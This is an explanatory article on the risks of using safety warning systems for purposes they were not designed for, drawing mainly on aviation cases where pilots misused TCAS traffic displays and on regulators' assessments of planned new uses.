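# Using safety warning systems for purposes they were not designed for

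## What is a warning system built to do, and what counts as using it for something else?

A warning system is equipment or software that detects a specified hazard and then alerts someone or triggers an action. Examples include smoke alarms, collision warnings in airliners, overfill alarms on fuel tanks and programs that check what an AI model writes. The part that observes and determines whether to alert is called the monitor. In AI, the monitor is a program or model that checks another system's inputs, outputs or internal states. Engineers specify and test a warning system for one job, but its users often give it others, some sensible and some dangerous. Proof that it does the first job well may be weak evidence that it does the others well.

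### The designed function

A home smoke alarm is a familiar example. The hazard is fire, which the alarm detects by its smoke. The users are the people in the home, many of them asleep. The response is to leave. *Smoke Alarm*, a tip sheet from the National Fire Protection Association (NFPA) in the United States, says alarms give early warning "so you can get outside quickly". The operating conditions include where the alarm is placed. *Why do I need smoke alarms?*, from Harrison County, Texas, advises residents to put alarms inside and outside every bedroom and on every level of the home, on the ceiling or high on a wall, and at least 10 feet (3 metres) from the stove, because cooking can set off an alarm that is too close.

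A warning system is designed for a particular hazard, user, expected response and set of operating conditions, and a change in any one of them can undo the protection. The NFPA credits working smoke alarms with halving the risk of dying in a reported home fire, but an alarm can only do this for people who then get out. According to the NFPA's standard, as quoted in a smoke-alarm manual headed *Fire Safety*, home warning systems can protect about half the occupants in potentially fatal fires. The others are often too close to the fire, too old or young, or too impaired to escape even with good warning, and the standard calls for assisted escape, rescue or protection in place for them. The alarm detects smoke as well in their homes as anywhere else, but they can't make the response it was designed to prompt.

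Engineers in other fields define an alarm in much the same terms. The international standard for alarms in process plants, quoted in IChemE (2021) from the Institution of Chemical Engineers, requires an audible or visible indication to the operator of a malfunction, deviation or abnormal condition "requiring a timely response". *Alarm Management*, a page by the consultancy exida, goes through this definition phrase by phrase and excludes messages meant for a manager or a maintenance technician, as well as limits whose crossing is only logged. For airliners, the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) asks designers to decide which condition should trigger an alert, what the pilots need to know and how to present it. Under its proposed rule, *Flightcrew Alerting* (2009), an event that the crew doesn't need to be aware of should not trigger an alert. The regulation that followed, *14 CFR 25.1322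 amendment 131* (2022), adds that crews must be able to detect and understand an alert in all foreseeable operating conditions, including when several alerts arrive together.

The European air traffic organisation's guidelines for short-term conflict alert (EUROCONTROL, 2017) give a fuller specification. Short-term conflict alert is a program that warns air traffic controllers when two aircraft are about to come closer than the rules permit. The hazard is this loss of separation, and the user is the controller, who must assess the situation without delay and act if necessary. The conditions are limited to aircraft whose transponders report their altitude, in airspace with adequate surveillance, and the program gives at most about two minutes' warning. Training must teach controllers when it works less well, such as when aircraft manoeuvre suddenly.

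### Normal control and safety nets

*White Paper on Multiple Independent Alerting Systems* (Kuchar, 1998) describes an operator who guides an aircraft, or a sector full of them, using ordinary sources of information: instruments, the view through the windscreen and the radio. These are enough under normal conditions, so the operator usually doesn't need a warning. The alerting system runs in the background to warn of events that the operator cannot observe or has missed.

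A safety net is a last-resort protection that acts only after the normal means of keeping safe have failed. One example is the Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS) that airliners carry. *Appreciating Value* (Rosenkrans, 2011) summarises FAA guidance that describes TCAS as a backup to looking out of the window, right-of-way rules and air traffic control. EUROCONTROL says the presence of conflict alert "is ignored when calculating sector capacity", meaning the amount of traffic that a controller's piece of airspace may take. This is presumably because planners who counted on the alert would send more aircraft through, and the alert would become part of the normal means of keeping safe, with less backup behind it. EUROCONTROL puts tools that help controllers handle more traffic in a separate class, decision support, because they may change how the controller works.

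Safety nets often have their own sensors and displays, which Kuchar describes as the general pattern. For example, a pilot looks for traffic through the windscreen, while TCAS estimates range and altitude from transponder messages. If a control and its backup shared a sensor, one fault could disable both. This happened at the Buncefield oil depot in England in December 2005. According to the regulators' account, the Competent Authority's *Buncefield*, a tank's level gauge stuck while petrol was still flowing in, and the three alarms that relied on it did not sound. A separate switch higher up the tank should have stopped the flow, but it was inoperable for an unrelated reason.

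Independence comes in degrees, though. Conflict alert has its own logic, which is not affected by fatigue or first impressions, but it uses the same surveillance data as the controller's screen, so a radar reflection can cause errors in both. A separate display or sound is meant to draw the controller's attention, but EUROCONTROL warns that a controller may miss the alert for the same reasons they missed the conflict. The designers have to make the display good enough for the response they intended, but they had no duty to make it good enough for anything else.

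### How to describe a monitor's performance

Every monitor reduces its observations to a signal, such as the density of smoke, the seconds until two aircraft meet, or a score for how suspicious a piece of text looks. The threshold is the level of that signal at which the monitor alerts. A more sensitive threshold catches more hazards but also produces more false alarms. Suppose a monitor checks 1,000 cases, of which 20 are real hazards.

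| | Monitor alerts | Monitor stays silent | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real hazard | 18 | 2 | 20 |
| Harmless case | 49 | 931 | 980 |
| Total | 67 | 933 | 1,000 |

The base rate is how common the hazard is among the cases the monitor checks, here 20 in 1,000, or 2%. The hit rate is the share of real hazards that trigger an alarm, here 18 of 20, or 90%. The false-alarm rate is the share of harmless cases that trigger one, here 49 of 980, or 5%. Precision is the share of alarms that point to a real hazard, here 18 of 67, or about 27%. Nearly three in four alarms are therefore false, even though the monitor detects most hazards and rarely alerts on harmless cases. That proportion would change with a different base rate, even if the monitor stayed the same.

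A demand is an occasion when a protective system has to act. Each of the 20 hazards is a demand, and the monitor failed on two of them. The number of demands matters a lot for a safety net, because its designers expect the normal means to deal with most problems before the safety net has to act.

EUROCONTROL distinguishes a false alert, where nothing in the situation needs attention, from a nuisance alert, which the program generates correctly by its own rules but is of no operational use. The false-alarm rate counts both. According to the FAA, both add to workload, reduce confidence in the system, worsen reactions to real alerts and sometimes lead the crew to take a wrong action.

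Even a monitor with good rates is not useful if the available response is poor. *RESCUE* (Ahmedt-Aristizabal, Khamis and colleagues, 2026) tested this on monitors that predict when an AI-controlled robot arm is about to fail at a task. The tests used simulation, so that a run could be saved at many points and restored to try different responses from the same moment. With one of the two control models, on a set of deliberately altered tasks, 66 runs failed. In 14 of these there was at least one point from which carrying on had, on a cautious estimate, at least an even chance of success. When the robot could also use a scripted recovery move, the number rose to 34. If the response was to stop the robot and start again, even an ideal detector that recognised every failure immediately could have a false-alarm rate of only 2.0 to 3.3% before needless restarts outweighed its benefit, under the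 study's weighting of restarts. The 5% in the table looks low, but it is above that limit. These figures come from simulated arms and one way of weighing a restart, but the usefulness of a smoke alarm depends on response and workload in the same way.

### Five kinds of second use

A second use is any use of a warning system outside its designed function. The cases fall into roughly five kinds.

- Reading the display as an instrument. Crews have manoeuvred on the TCAS traffic display alone, without having seen the other aircraft, according to the FAA report that Rosenkrans summarises.
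- Adding new hazards to an old alarm. In British train cabs the horn of the Automatic Warning System (AWS) came to warn of speed restrictions as well as signals.
- Relying on the backup as the normal control. Control-room staff at Buncefield had a practice of "working to alarms", so that an alarm, and not the watched level of the tank, prompted them to act.
- Applying the monitor to a new population or task. TCAS suits ordinary traffic, but Kuchar notes that nobody optimised it for approaches to closely spaced parallel runways, where aircraft fly near each other on purpose.
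- Using the output to reward or punish. An airline might grade its pilots by the number of collision warnings they set off. Even without such a scheme, the FAA names "fear of later FAA scrutiny" as a reason why a crew might respond late to TCAS.

A practice can fit more than one of these categories. If a manager applies an alarm to a new group of workers and then docks their pay based on it, both the population and the purpose have changed.

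Some second uses are planned and approved. The FAA wants red, amber and yellow kept mostly for alerts, so that pilots do not become desensitized to them, but it lets weather radar and terrain displays use the same colours. The FAA's final rule, *Flightcrew Alerting* (2010), requires such uses to have a demonstrated operational need and no adverse effect on alerting. It gives marketing as an example of a purpose that would typically fail this test.

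Recorded alerts also have a planned second use. EUROCONTROL recommends that authorities keep a record of every conflict alert and analyse the justified ones for weaknesses in airspace design and procedures. The European ATM Master Plan, which covers air traffic management, also proposes using them to find "hot spots". This is slightly at odds with EUROCONTROL's definition of a safety net, whose "sole purpose" is to provide timely alerts, because the analyst is a new user who responds to alerts differently from a controller. But the analyst reads the record afterwards and the controller's alert doesn't change, so this use seems unlikely to do much harm, at least until somebody uses the record to judge individual controllers.

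Informal uses develop without anyone deciding on them. The pilots who used the traffic display to manoeuvre sometimes went against their clearance from air traffic control, and possibly against a limitation in the aircraft's flight manual. Nobody had proposed the practice, so nobody had assessed it. An informal use can still be harmless, and approval does not guarantee a good outcome, but planning a use gives someone the occasion to look for problems beforehand.

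A second use also differs from a malfunction. When a faulty transponder makes TCAS warn of an aircraft that does not exist, the equipment has failed to do what it was designed to do. In a second use, the equipment may work exactly as its makers specified while someone relies on it for another purpose. One way to tell the two apart is to ask whether the system would still pass its original tests. At Buncefield it would not have, because the gauge stuck and the high-level switch was inoperable. But the habit of working to alarms would have been a second use even if every part had worked. The faults and the habit made each other worse, since staff who wait for an alarm are less likely to notice that it has stopped working.

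### Why people do it

The simplest reason people use a warning system for something else is that it is already there. The FAA counted about 25,000 TCAS units aboard aircraft by 2011, each with a traffic display in front of the crew. People also come to trust a warning system because it usually works, and they easily extend that trust to related tasks. Work pressure makes it harder to resist relying on an alarm to signal when something needs attention. At Buncefield, the Competent Authority found that the amount of fuel passing through had increased and that control-room staff had little control over flow rates and delivery times on two of the site's three pipelines.

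Building a separate system for the new purpose costs money and often takes years. Revising the rules alone can be slow. The FAA asked an advisory committee to review its 1977 cockpit alerting rule in April 2002 and published the new version in November 2010. Refusing to use an existing system in the meantime leaves people with no warning of the hazard.

Reusing an existing warning system may improve safety as well as save money. Every additional device competes for the operator's attention, and Kuchar warns of extra displays, contradictory commands and pilots having to work out which of two systems to believe. Adding a function to a familiar alarm may avoid some of these problems. But he also notes that certification and training may be simpler for a separate new system than for changes to an existing one, because the old system's functions stay the same. Reuse therefore doesn't always save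 money once the change has to be proven safe.

A good record is the weakest of the usual reasons for using a warning system for a new purpose. If a smoke alarm has woken a family of able-bodied adults every time, that is no evidence that it would protect a neighbour who cannot get out of bed, however many more times it works for the same family.

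## Can pilots use a collision-warning display to keep their distance?

The TCAS traffic display looks like a small radar screen, with nearby aircraft as symbols around the crew's own. Pilots have used it to turn away from traffic, to dispute a controller's instructions and to adjust their spacing behind the aircraft ahead. The display can't support any of these uses on its own, even when every part of TCAS works as specified. TCAS bases its avoidance instructions on range and altitude, for which it has good data. A symbol's position on the screen depends partly on bearing, the direction from one aircraft to another, which TCAS measures poorly. The display also lacks most of the information controllers use to keep aircraft apart.

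### From a radio reply to an instruction to climb

TCAS works without ground equipment. According to the FAA's *Operational Use of Airborne Collision Avoidance Systems* (2024), it first picks up short messages that the transponders of nearby aircraft broadcast unprompted. It then queries each transponder individually and receives a reply. TCAS can do this out to a nominal range of at least 14 nautical miles (about 26 km), and it queries close aircraft more often than distant ones.

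TCAS uses each reply to determine the other aircraft's range, altitude and bearing. It calculates the range from the time between query and reply, which grows by about 12 microseconds for every mile between the aircraft. The reply includes the other aircraft's own altimeter reading. TCAS estimates the bearing from the direction in which the reply arrives at its antenna.

TCAS uses a series of ranges to calculate how fast the two aircraft are closing, and then the time to their closest approach. The simplified formula is τ = r / c, where r is the range and c is the closing speed. If two airliners fly head-on at 480 knots each, they close at 960 knots, or 16 nautical miles a minute, so at a range of 8 nautical miles τ is 30 seconds.

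When τ falls below a first threshold, TCAS issues a traffic advisory. The crew hears "Traffic, traffic" and the symbol turns into a yellow or amber circle. At a second, shorter threshold, TCAS issues a resolution advisory and the symbol becomes a red square. TCAS also alerts at a fixed distance, because time alone would be a poor guide when the aircraft are closing slowly. At a closing speed of 60 knots, for example, 48 seconds corresponds to only 0.8 miles, and a small turn by either aircraft could close that gap quickly. The thresholds grow with altitude, as these FAA values show.

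| Own altitude | Traffic advisory | Resolution advisory |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000–2,350 ft above ground | 25 s or 0.33 miles | 15 s or 0.20 miles |
| 5,000–10,000 ft | 40 s or 0.75 miles | 25 s or 0.55 miles |
| 20,000–42,000 ft | 48 s or 1.30 miles | 35 s or 1.10 miles |

TCAS also applies limits on the altitude difference. In the head-on example at cruising height, the crew would get the traffic advisory at about 13 miles and the resolution advisory at about 9.

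To choose the resolution advisory, TCAS projects the other aircraft's path from its range and altitude, then selects the direction, up or down, that gives the larger vertical gap at the closest point. It is designed to choose the smallest change to the current flight path that provides enough vertical separation. If both aircraft carry TCAS, the two units exchange their selected directions by transponder so that one crew climbs while the other descends. The pilot hears an instruction such as "Climb, climb", sees which vertical speeds to fly and which to avoid, and has five seconds to start responding.

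A newer system, ACAS Xa, replaces the fixed times with an estimate of collision risk but gives the crew almost the same advisories. The European Union (2025) accepts either ACAS Xa or version 7.1 of TCAS II on airliners that must carry such equipment. TCAS II gives resolution advisories, unlike the older TCAS I, which gives only traffic advisories.

### An error that matters only to a pilot who steers by it

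TCAS II gives pilots only vertical instructions, such as to climb or descend. EUROCONTROL's *Incorrect use of the TCAS traffic display* (2005) notes that it doesn't need the other aircraft's bearing to produce them. TCAS can therefore issue a resolution advisory against an aircraft even when it has no bearing for it. The FAA explains that the display then replaces the aircraft's symbol with a line of text giving its range, its relative altitude and an arrow for climb or descent.

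According to EUROCONTROL, the bearing error is usually no more than 5 degrees but can exceed 30. At a range of 20 miles, a 5-degree error puts the symbol about 1.7 miles to one side of the aircraft's true position, and a 30-degree error puts it 10 miles off. These errors are about a third of and twice the 5 miles that controllers had to keep between aircraft horizontally in several of the events below, unless the aircraft were far enough apart in altitude.

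The error also changes from one moment to the next, so a symbol can jump. In a TCAS trial, an aircraft flying straight ahead of the crew appeared 17 degrees to the right, then 26 degrees to the left six seconds later, and then at 2 degrees, close to its true position, after another six seconds. A pilot turning away from the symbol would have gone left at first and right six seconds later. At worst, a target on one side of the aircraft can appear on the other. Tests of the vertical instructions would not show how unsafe it is to turn by the display.

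One incident in EUROCONTROL's 2005 bulletin involved both uses. A Fokker 100 was descending through 12,000 feet when two targets appeared ahead and to the left, 1,500 feet below. The pilot followed a TCAS instruction to climb, but also decided to turn right, which was not part of the instruction. The turn cut the horizontal distance to 0.2 miles, and only the climb kept the aircraft safely apart. EUROCONTROL doesn't say whether the pilot turned because of a bearing error or a misreading of the display.

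### Why crossing traffic seems to come straight at you

Even if its bearings were perfect, the TCAS display would still pose a problem because it shows the motion of other aircraft relative to the crew's own, which stays in one place on the screen. The controller's radar has a fixed reference, so a symbol on it moves the way the aircraft moves over the ground.

Suppose a crew flies north at 480 knots while another aircraft flies east at the same speed. Each aircraft travels 8 miles in one minute. Because the display holds the crew's aircraft still, the other aircraft's symbol moves 8 miles to the right and 8 miles down the screen. The symbol therefore approaches diagonally, at 45 degrees, even though the aircraft's tracks cross at 90 degrees.

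The same reasoning works for any crossing angle. If two aircraft fly at equal speeds on tracks that differ by θ degrees, the other aircraft's true track is 180 − θ degrees away from head-on, but its symbol moves along a line 90 − θ/2 degrees away from head-on. The second angle is half the first, so crossing traffic always looks more head-on than it is. The mismatch is larger still when the crew is overtaking an aircraft flying the same way, because its symbol moves down the screen towards them like oncoming traffic.

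This misled the pilot of a Boeing 767 in EUROCONTROL's main example. The 767 was flying just south of east at 29,000 feet, and an MD80 at the same level was heading south-west across its path. The 767 was going to pass about 15 miles behind the MD80. When the aircraft were still 80 miles apart, the controller had told both crews to hold their headings to keep it that way. A minute before the tracks crossed, he told the 767 crew that the MD80 was at eleven o'clock, 25 miles away, moving left to right.

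The pilot couldn't match this description to the target on his display, which seemed to be approaching from almost straight ahead. He asked where "this twelve o'clock traffic" was going, and the controller updated him. He then turned 20 degrees to the right. The distance shrank quickly, both crews got a traffic advisory, and the 767 pilot began to descend as well. The two aircraft came within 2 miles of each other.

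The MD80 was doing 520 knots over the ground and the 767 was doing 470. The MD80's true track was 63 degrees away from head-on, but at those speeds and headings its symbol would have moved along a line only about 33 degrees away. The MD80 was crossing to the pilot's right, so when he turned right he followed it. The display also hid the effect of his turn, because when an aircraft turns 20 degrees to the right, everything on its display swings 20 degrees to the left. The MD80's symbol should have moved across to the right-hand side, but it stayed on the left and still appeared to be coming towards him.

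The controller could see that the 767 would pass behind, because his screen drew a line from each aircraft to where it would be in three minutes, which for the MD80 was 26 miles ahead. The pilot's display had no such lines, so he would have had to work out the other aircraft's future position from the movement of its symbol.

In another of EUROCONTROL's cases, the crew delayed a turn that would have kept them safe. A DC10 and a Boeing 747 were on a collision course at 35,000 feet. Two and a half minutes before they would have met, the controller told the 747 to turn 30 degrees left. The 747 pilot saw a target to his left at the same level and asked the controller to confirm. Thirty seconds later he objected that the turn would aim them at another aircraft. By the time he accepted the instruction, it was too late to keep the required distance, and the aircraft passed 1.6 miles apart. Afterwards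 he told the controller that "on the TCAS you sent us straight into the aircraft".

He was right that the turn pointed the 747 closer to where the DC10 was, but the DC10 would have moved on by the time he got there. EUROCONTROL doesn't give the speeds, but if both aircraft were flying at 480 knots, the DC10 was 20 miles away and 60 degrees to the left of the 747's nose when the controller gave the instruction. The turn would have brought the nose to within 30 degrees of the DC10's symbol, which looks alarming, but it would have kept the aircraft just over 5 miles apart at their closest. EUROCONTROL's analysis also found that a prompt turn would have achieved 5 miles.

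Such misjudgements don't always have serious consequences. EUROCONTROL's *ATC Matters* (2016) describes a Boeing 777 crew who turned left to "avoid traffic" at their ten o'clock, an Airbus A319 that controllers expected to pass more than 10 miles away. The turn reduced the distance to 9 miles, and neither crew got a traffic advisory. The controller explained that 5 miles was enough, but the 777 crew replied "too close, too close", apparently unaware that their own turn had brought the A319 closer.

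### What the display leaves out

Even a pilot who could do the geometry in his head couldn't tell from the display what a controller has just cleared another aircraft to do. EUROCONTROL's *Manoeuvring based on traffic display* (2023) describes a then recent event in which a crew lacked this information. Two aircraft were due to cross at right angles, one at 33,000 feet and the other at 34,000, with 7 miles between them horizontally. The crew of the lower aircraft asked to climb to 35,000 feet, and the controller agreed because 7 miles was more than the minimum of 5. Soon after the climb began, the upper aircraft turned about 20 degrees left to avoid bad weather. Its crew had checked the TCAS display and judged that they were not in conflict with anyone.

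The turn reduced the expected horizontal distance between the aircraft from 7 miles to 0.8 while the lower one was climbing through the other's level. The controller told the lower aircraft's crew to climb as fast as they could. They climbed at 2,900 feet a minute, which was enough to prevent a loss of separation. At that rate, the full 2,000-foot climb takes about 41 seconds.

The weather was a good reason to turn, and the crew said the radio frequency was too busy to tell the controller first. But the controller had approved the climb assuming that the upper aircraft would keep going straight. EUROCONTROL advises controllers to issue a heading instruction in such cases, so that the crew knows they have to stay on course.

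Vertical movement is also hard to read. The symbol's label gives relative altitude in steps of 100 feet, and an arrow appears when the other aircraft climbs or descends at more than 500 feet a minute. The arrow looks the same at 600 feet a minute as at 3,000. Modern transponders report altitude in steps of 25 feet, and TCAS uses this finer data, so a crew trying to predict a conflict from the screen has less precise information than TCAS does.

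Some aircraft don't appear on the display. TCAS II can't track an aircraft that has no working transponder. In busy airspace its range may shrink to 5 miles, according to EUROCONTROL's 2005 bulletin, and some installations at the time showed no more than eight targets. The normal display setting also hides traffic more than 2,700 feet above or below the pilot's own aircraft, unless that traffic triggers an advisory.

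TCAS displays only aircraft with working transponders, so pilots can mistake one aircraft for another. In one case a controller told a descending crew that they would have to wait for traffic to pass before going lower. The pilot replied "We have him on TCAS", but he was looking at a different aircraft. The one the controller meant had a transponder failure and was visible only on the controller's primary radar, which detects echoes and needs no transponder. In another case a pilot reported a TCAS fault because the display showed an aircraft descending while he could see a fighter climbing. There were two fighters, and only the descending one had its transponder on.

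The absence of a TCAS alert does not prove that spacing is adequate. Engineers set the alert thresholds to warn of a risk of collision, which is a much narrower condition than a loss of separation. Two airliners at cruising height, one behind the other at nearly the same speed, may get no traffic advisory until they are about 1.3 miles apart, even where a controller has to keep them 5 miles apart.

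Spacing on the approach to an airport also depends on the plan for all the aircraft in the queue. A controller at a major European airport reported that an A340 crew, watching the aircraft ahead on TCAS, slowed down to increase the gap miles earlier than they should have. An A320 ended up only 4 miles behind them, and the controller had to send it through an S-shaped detour. The A340 crew may well have judged the gap ahead of them correctly, but the controller also had to manage the gap behind them.

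### Watching the screen and missing the radio

As a warning system, TCAS needs little attention until it gives an alert. It issues voice alerts and climb or descend instructions whatever display range the crew has selected, so pilots do not have to follow the symbols to be protected. A pilot who uses the display to hold a distance has to keep looking at it, because the symbols move continuously and the computer gives no warning when the spacing drifts.

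Another controller at the same airport reported that a crew on approach was watching the preceding aircraft on the display and didn't turn when they should have. The pilot then failed to answer two instructions. The controller had to tell the next aircraft to climb back to 4,000 feet and put all the others on headings that would delay them. When the pilot finally replied, he said, "I can't listen to you, I must monitor my TCAS". EUROCONTROL reprints the report without the pilot's account.

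The display was meant to help crews find traffic outside the window, but time spent watching it leaves them less time to look outside. The FAA advises frequent outside scans. After a traffic advisory, it advises that the pilot who is flying keep flying and prepare for a possible resolution advisory, while the other pilot reads out where the traffic is and helps look for it. Some TCAS units have a pop-up setting that hides other aircraft until an advisory occurs. This removes most of the temptation to steer by the screen, but also the early view of traffic that makes the display useful.

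What pilots say about the display can also confuse controllers. In one event in EUROCONTROL's 2016 bulletin, a stray military fighter turned towards a Boeing 737 and triggered a traffic advisory. The 737 pilot made a partly unintelligible call containing the words "TCAS traffic" and "avoiding", and the controller thought the crew was following a resolution advisory. Under international rules, a controller stops being responsible for separating an aircraft once its crew departs from a clearance to follow such an advisory, so he gave no more instructions and told the pilot to continue as required. But TCAS had not issued a resolution advisory, because the conflict had not met its threshold for one, and the 737 hadn't changed course. The aircraft passed 1.6 miles and 1,100 feet apart.

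The FAA tells pilots not to answer a controller's traffic information with phrases such as "we have it on TCAS". The useful answers are "traffic in sight" and "negative contact", because the controller can tell from them whether the crew has actually seen the aircraft.

### What the display is good for

The display is still useful for its intended job of helping pilots find other aircraft, which tolerates much larger errors than steering does because pilots only need to know roughly where to look. Controllers describe positions by the hours of a clock, each of which covers 30 degrees, so an error of 5 degrees hardly matters, and a large one may only make the pilot look towards the neighbouring hour. The label also shows whether to look up or down, and the FAA points out that TCAS has more current and more precise altitude data than the controller's screen shows.

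The FAA recommends that after a traffic advisory, pilots use the bearing, range, relative altitude and vertical trend to find the aircraft, then check that the aircraft in sight is the one that caused the advisory. Pilots can still misjudge what they see. A heavy aircraft at low speed flies with its nose up and may look as if it is climbing when it is level. The advisory also prepares the crew for the few seconds in which they may have to act.

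Crews may make one adjustment because of nearby traffic. The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the United Nations agency that sets international aviation rules, recommends that they slow their climb or descent to 1,500 feet a minute or less over the last 1,000 feet when they know of another aircraft at the next level. A high vertical speed close to another aircraft can set off a resolution advisory even though the crew intends to level off. But the recommendation doesn't apply when the controller has specified a vertical speed, which a Boeing 737 crew in the 2016 bulletin seems to have overlooked. The controller had told them to descend at 2,000 feet a minute past a Boeing 767 about 6 miles to one side. After a traffic advisory, they said they would level off above it, citing company procedures. The aircraft passed 5.9 miles apart, which was enough separation without any difference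 in altitude.

### The ban and the reasons for it

ICAO's rule is that "pilots shall not manoeuvre their aircraft in response to traffic advisories (TAs) only". Its training guidelines also rule out manoeuvres based solely on the display. Crews must, however, follow a resolution advisory, even against a controller's instruction. In a circular that came into force in November 2024, the FAA advises pilots to stay with their assigned clearance after a traffic advisory and not to change their flight path in anticipation of what a resolution advisory might require. EUROCONTROL's *ACAS Guide* (2025) also has a section on manoeuvring by the display.

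Crews may still ask questions. In 2016, EUROCONTROL advised pilots in doubt to ask the controller before manoeuvring, although its 2005 bulletin says that pilots must not challenge an instruction based on the display alone. But asking takes time, and in the 747 event the questions used up the time for a safe turn. A crew unsure about a turn instruction is probably better off starting the turn while they ask.

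The ban has not ended the practice. EUROCONTROL's later bulletin 22 reports several new events in which crews ignored heading or vertical speed instructions after a traffic advisory or a look at the display, and the 2023 bulletin adds another. These cases show how the practice goes wrong but can't be used to estimate how often, because EUROCONTROL chose them to teach a lesson and nobody files a report when a glance at the display leads to a harmless turn. The geometry explains why well-trained pilots could make the same mistake again.

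*Incorrect use of TCAS Traffic Display*, an article on the aviation safety site SKYbrary, quotes ICAO's reasons for the ban, which are limited bearing accuracy and the difficulty of reading vertical speed from the display. The FAA also says that the bearing isn't accurate enough for turns, and gives the example of a 90-degree crossing that looks like 45. But that crossing would look the same with a perfect sensor, because the distortion comes from holding the crew's own aircraft still on the screen, not from bearing error.

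The distinction matters more as the equipment improves, because a pilot who thought poor bearings were the main problem might reasonably conclude that a better display had made the ban obsolete. Many aircraft now broadcast their satellite-based position, and ACAS Xa can use these reports once it has checked them against its own measurements. Some newer displays also identify the other aircraft. According to EUROCONTROL, the 767 pilot misjudged relative motion and the crew that turned for weather was mistaken about another aircraft's clearance, and a more accurate bearing would have corrected neither mistake. Regulators have approved some specific procedures that use collision-avoidance equipment in new ways, but only after assessing each one separately.

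## How has aviation assessed planned new uses of collision-avoidance equipment?

Plans to use the traffic display to help aircraft fly closer together over oceans go back several decades. Controllers have to leave large gaps between aircraft there because radar doesn't reach. Two early designs relied on TCAS, but the procedure that ICAO eventually adopted takes its distances from another source and keeps TCAS as a safety net.

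### A long-range TCAS for ocean crossings

MITRE, a US research organisation, worked out one of these designs for NASA. *A Concept for Reducing Oceanic Separation Minima* (Love, McFarland and Ludwick, 1984) proposed a modified TCAS for the parallel tracks that airliners follow across the ocean. On the North Atlantic, the tracks were 60 nautical miles apart and the flight levels were 2,000 feet apart. Aircraft on the same track and level had to be ten minutes apart.

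The gaps were large because nobody could check where the aircraft were. Crews reported their positions at intervals over long-distance radio to an operator, who passed them to the controller, and one exchange could take ten minutes or more. The wide spacing kept many flights away from the routes and heights where they would have burned the least fuel. Love and colleagues cite an estimate that closer spacing might save hundreds of millions of dollars over twenty years on the North Atlantic alone.

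TCAS warned too late for the planned use, in which the crews of two aircraft that strayed towards each other would talk by radio and agree on who should do what. This needed at least two minutes. Two airliners flying head-on at 480 knots each would together cover 32 miles in that time, and the FAA gives the nominal range of today's equipment as 14 miles. The modified TCAS would therefore have had a stronger transmitter and a more sensitive receiver, giving it a range of up to 40 miles. It would also have obtained the other aircraft's call sign, so that the crew knew whom to call, and filtered out traffic due to pass far to one side. A switch would have returned it to normal mode, in which it had to behave exactly like an unmodified TCAS. The usual instructions to climb or descend would have remained available in both modes.

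Love and colleagues concluded that this system should make it possible to halve the spacing between tracks and between aircraft on the same track. They based this on engineering analysis, without cockpit simulations, and listed open questions, such as whether TCAS bearings were accurate enough for pilots to turn by and whether crews with different first languages could negotiate a way out of a conflict.

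They also said that aircraft would still depend mainly on the planned tracks for separation, with the display as protection against deviations. But the navigation rules allowed an aircraft to spend up to 0.053% of its time more than 30 miles off course. An aircraft 30 miles off course is halfway to the next track when tracks are 60 miles apart, but on the next track when they are 30 miles apart. The proposal did not make navigation more accurate, so TCAS would have had to make up for the lost margin. EUROCONTROL avoids relying on conflict alert in this way by leaving it out of its calculations of how much traffic a controller can handle.

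### Climbing past the aircraft ahead

From 1994, crews over the Pacific tried a more modest procedure, the in-trail climb. An airliner on a long flight gets lighter as it burns fuel and flies more efficiently higher up, but another aircraft a little way ahead may occupy the level it has to climb through. The crew could use the TCAS display to show that the gap was large enough. United Airlines estimated that this could save up to 18,000 kg of fuel on an average long-distance flight, according to Norris, a reporter for *Flight International*.

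The crew behind found the aircraft ahead on the display and called its pilots by radio. Because TCAS displays typically don't show aircraft names, the pilots ahead switched their transponder off and on while the crew behind watched for the symbol to disappear and return. The crew behind then reported the distance to the controller and asked to climb. Hopkins explained in the same magazine that the controller decided whether to allow the climb and remained responsible for separation.

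This use avoided much of the trouble pilots have when they steer by the display. When one aircraft follows another along the same track, the distance between them is almost exactly the range, which TCAS measures well, so an error in bearing hardly matters. The crew of the following aircraft also didn't have to predict where a crossing aircraft would go.

Norris reports a review that found 48 requests between September 1994 and October 1995, of which controllers approved 29. The others failed because of other traffic or missing information, or because the crew withdrew after hearing of turbulence ahead. Talking to the aircraft in front took one to five minutes, and the controller's answer took another seven minutes on average. When Norris wrote, Delta and United had taken part, and Northwest, American and Singapore Airlines were about to join.

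Most climbs began with the aircraft about 18 miles apart, and the gap never shrank by more than 3 miles. Norris writes that most climbs ended with the climbing aircraft 18 miles in front, but it could not have overtaken the other aircraft by gaining at most 3 miles. He probably meant that the other aircraft was still about 18 miles ahead.

Crews asked for a display that reached 80 miles, when theirs reached just over 40. Norris doesn't give their reason, but it may have been the ordinary ten-minute spacing rule. At 480 knots, ten minutes of flight is 80 miles. An aircraft anywhere within that distance could block a climb, but the display covered only about the nearer half. A longer range would also have let crews start the radio calls earlier.

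According to an FAA official, pilots and controllers were comfortable with the procedure and pilots trusted the equipment. This is useful evidence about whether people could carry it out, but 29 climbs are far too few to reveal much about collision risk. Aviation Week's *FAA Weighs Expanding In-Trail Climb Program* reports that the FAA considered extending the procedure to the North Atlantic. However, airlines never used it widely. *Possible In Trail Climb Procedure Trial Using ADS-B* (Dunstone, 2005) attributes this mainly to the difficulty of identifying the aircraft ahead.

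Briefly switching off the transponder of the aircraft ahead to identify its TCAS symbol also reduced safety. It hid that aircraft from other crews' TCAS, and the FAA warns that switching off a transponder may put the aircraft's own TCAS on standby too. The danger was small because the aircraft were 18 miles apart and at different levels, but it would have been greater if the crews had misjudged which aircraft was which.

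### ICAO's conditions

While the Pacific trial was under way, an ICAO panel was growing concerned that using the equipment for anything besides collision avoidance could make it worse at avoiding collisions. In 1995 the term "airborne separation assistance system" (ASAS) came into use for equipment that would help crews keep their distance from other aircraft. ICAO (2003), a draft circular for that year's Air Navigation Conference, says the term was a reaction to pressure to use the TCAS display for other purposes. The circular takes the pressure as a sign that a proper traffic picture would be valuable to pilots, and sets out what would have to be proved about a system designed to provide one.

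ICAO requires a separate safety assessment for each application, because the risk depends on how people use the equipment. For example, helping a crew understand the traffic around them doesn't change the controller's job, but making the crew responsible for staying clear of a particular aircraft changes both the controller's job and the crew's. The assessors first describe the procedure, the airspace and everyone's duties, then work out the worst effect of each possible failure. Failures with worse effects must be rarer. The assessors then divide the resulting requirements among the equipment, the crew and the controllers.

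The target is no more than 1.5 × 10⁻⁸ collisions per flight hour, or about one every 67 million hours. The procedure has to meet this target without help from TCAS, across the full realistic range of crew and controller behavior, including mistakes.

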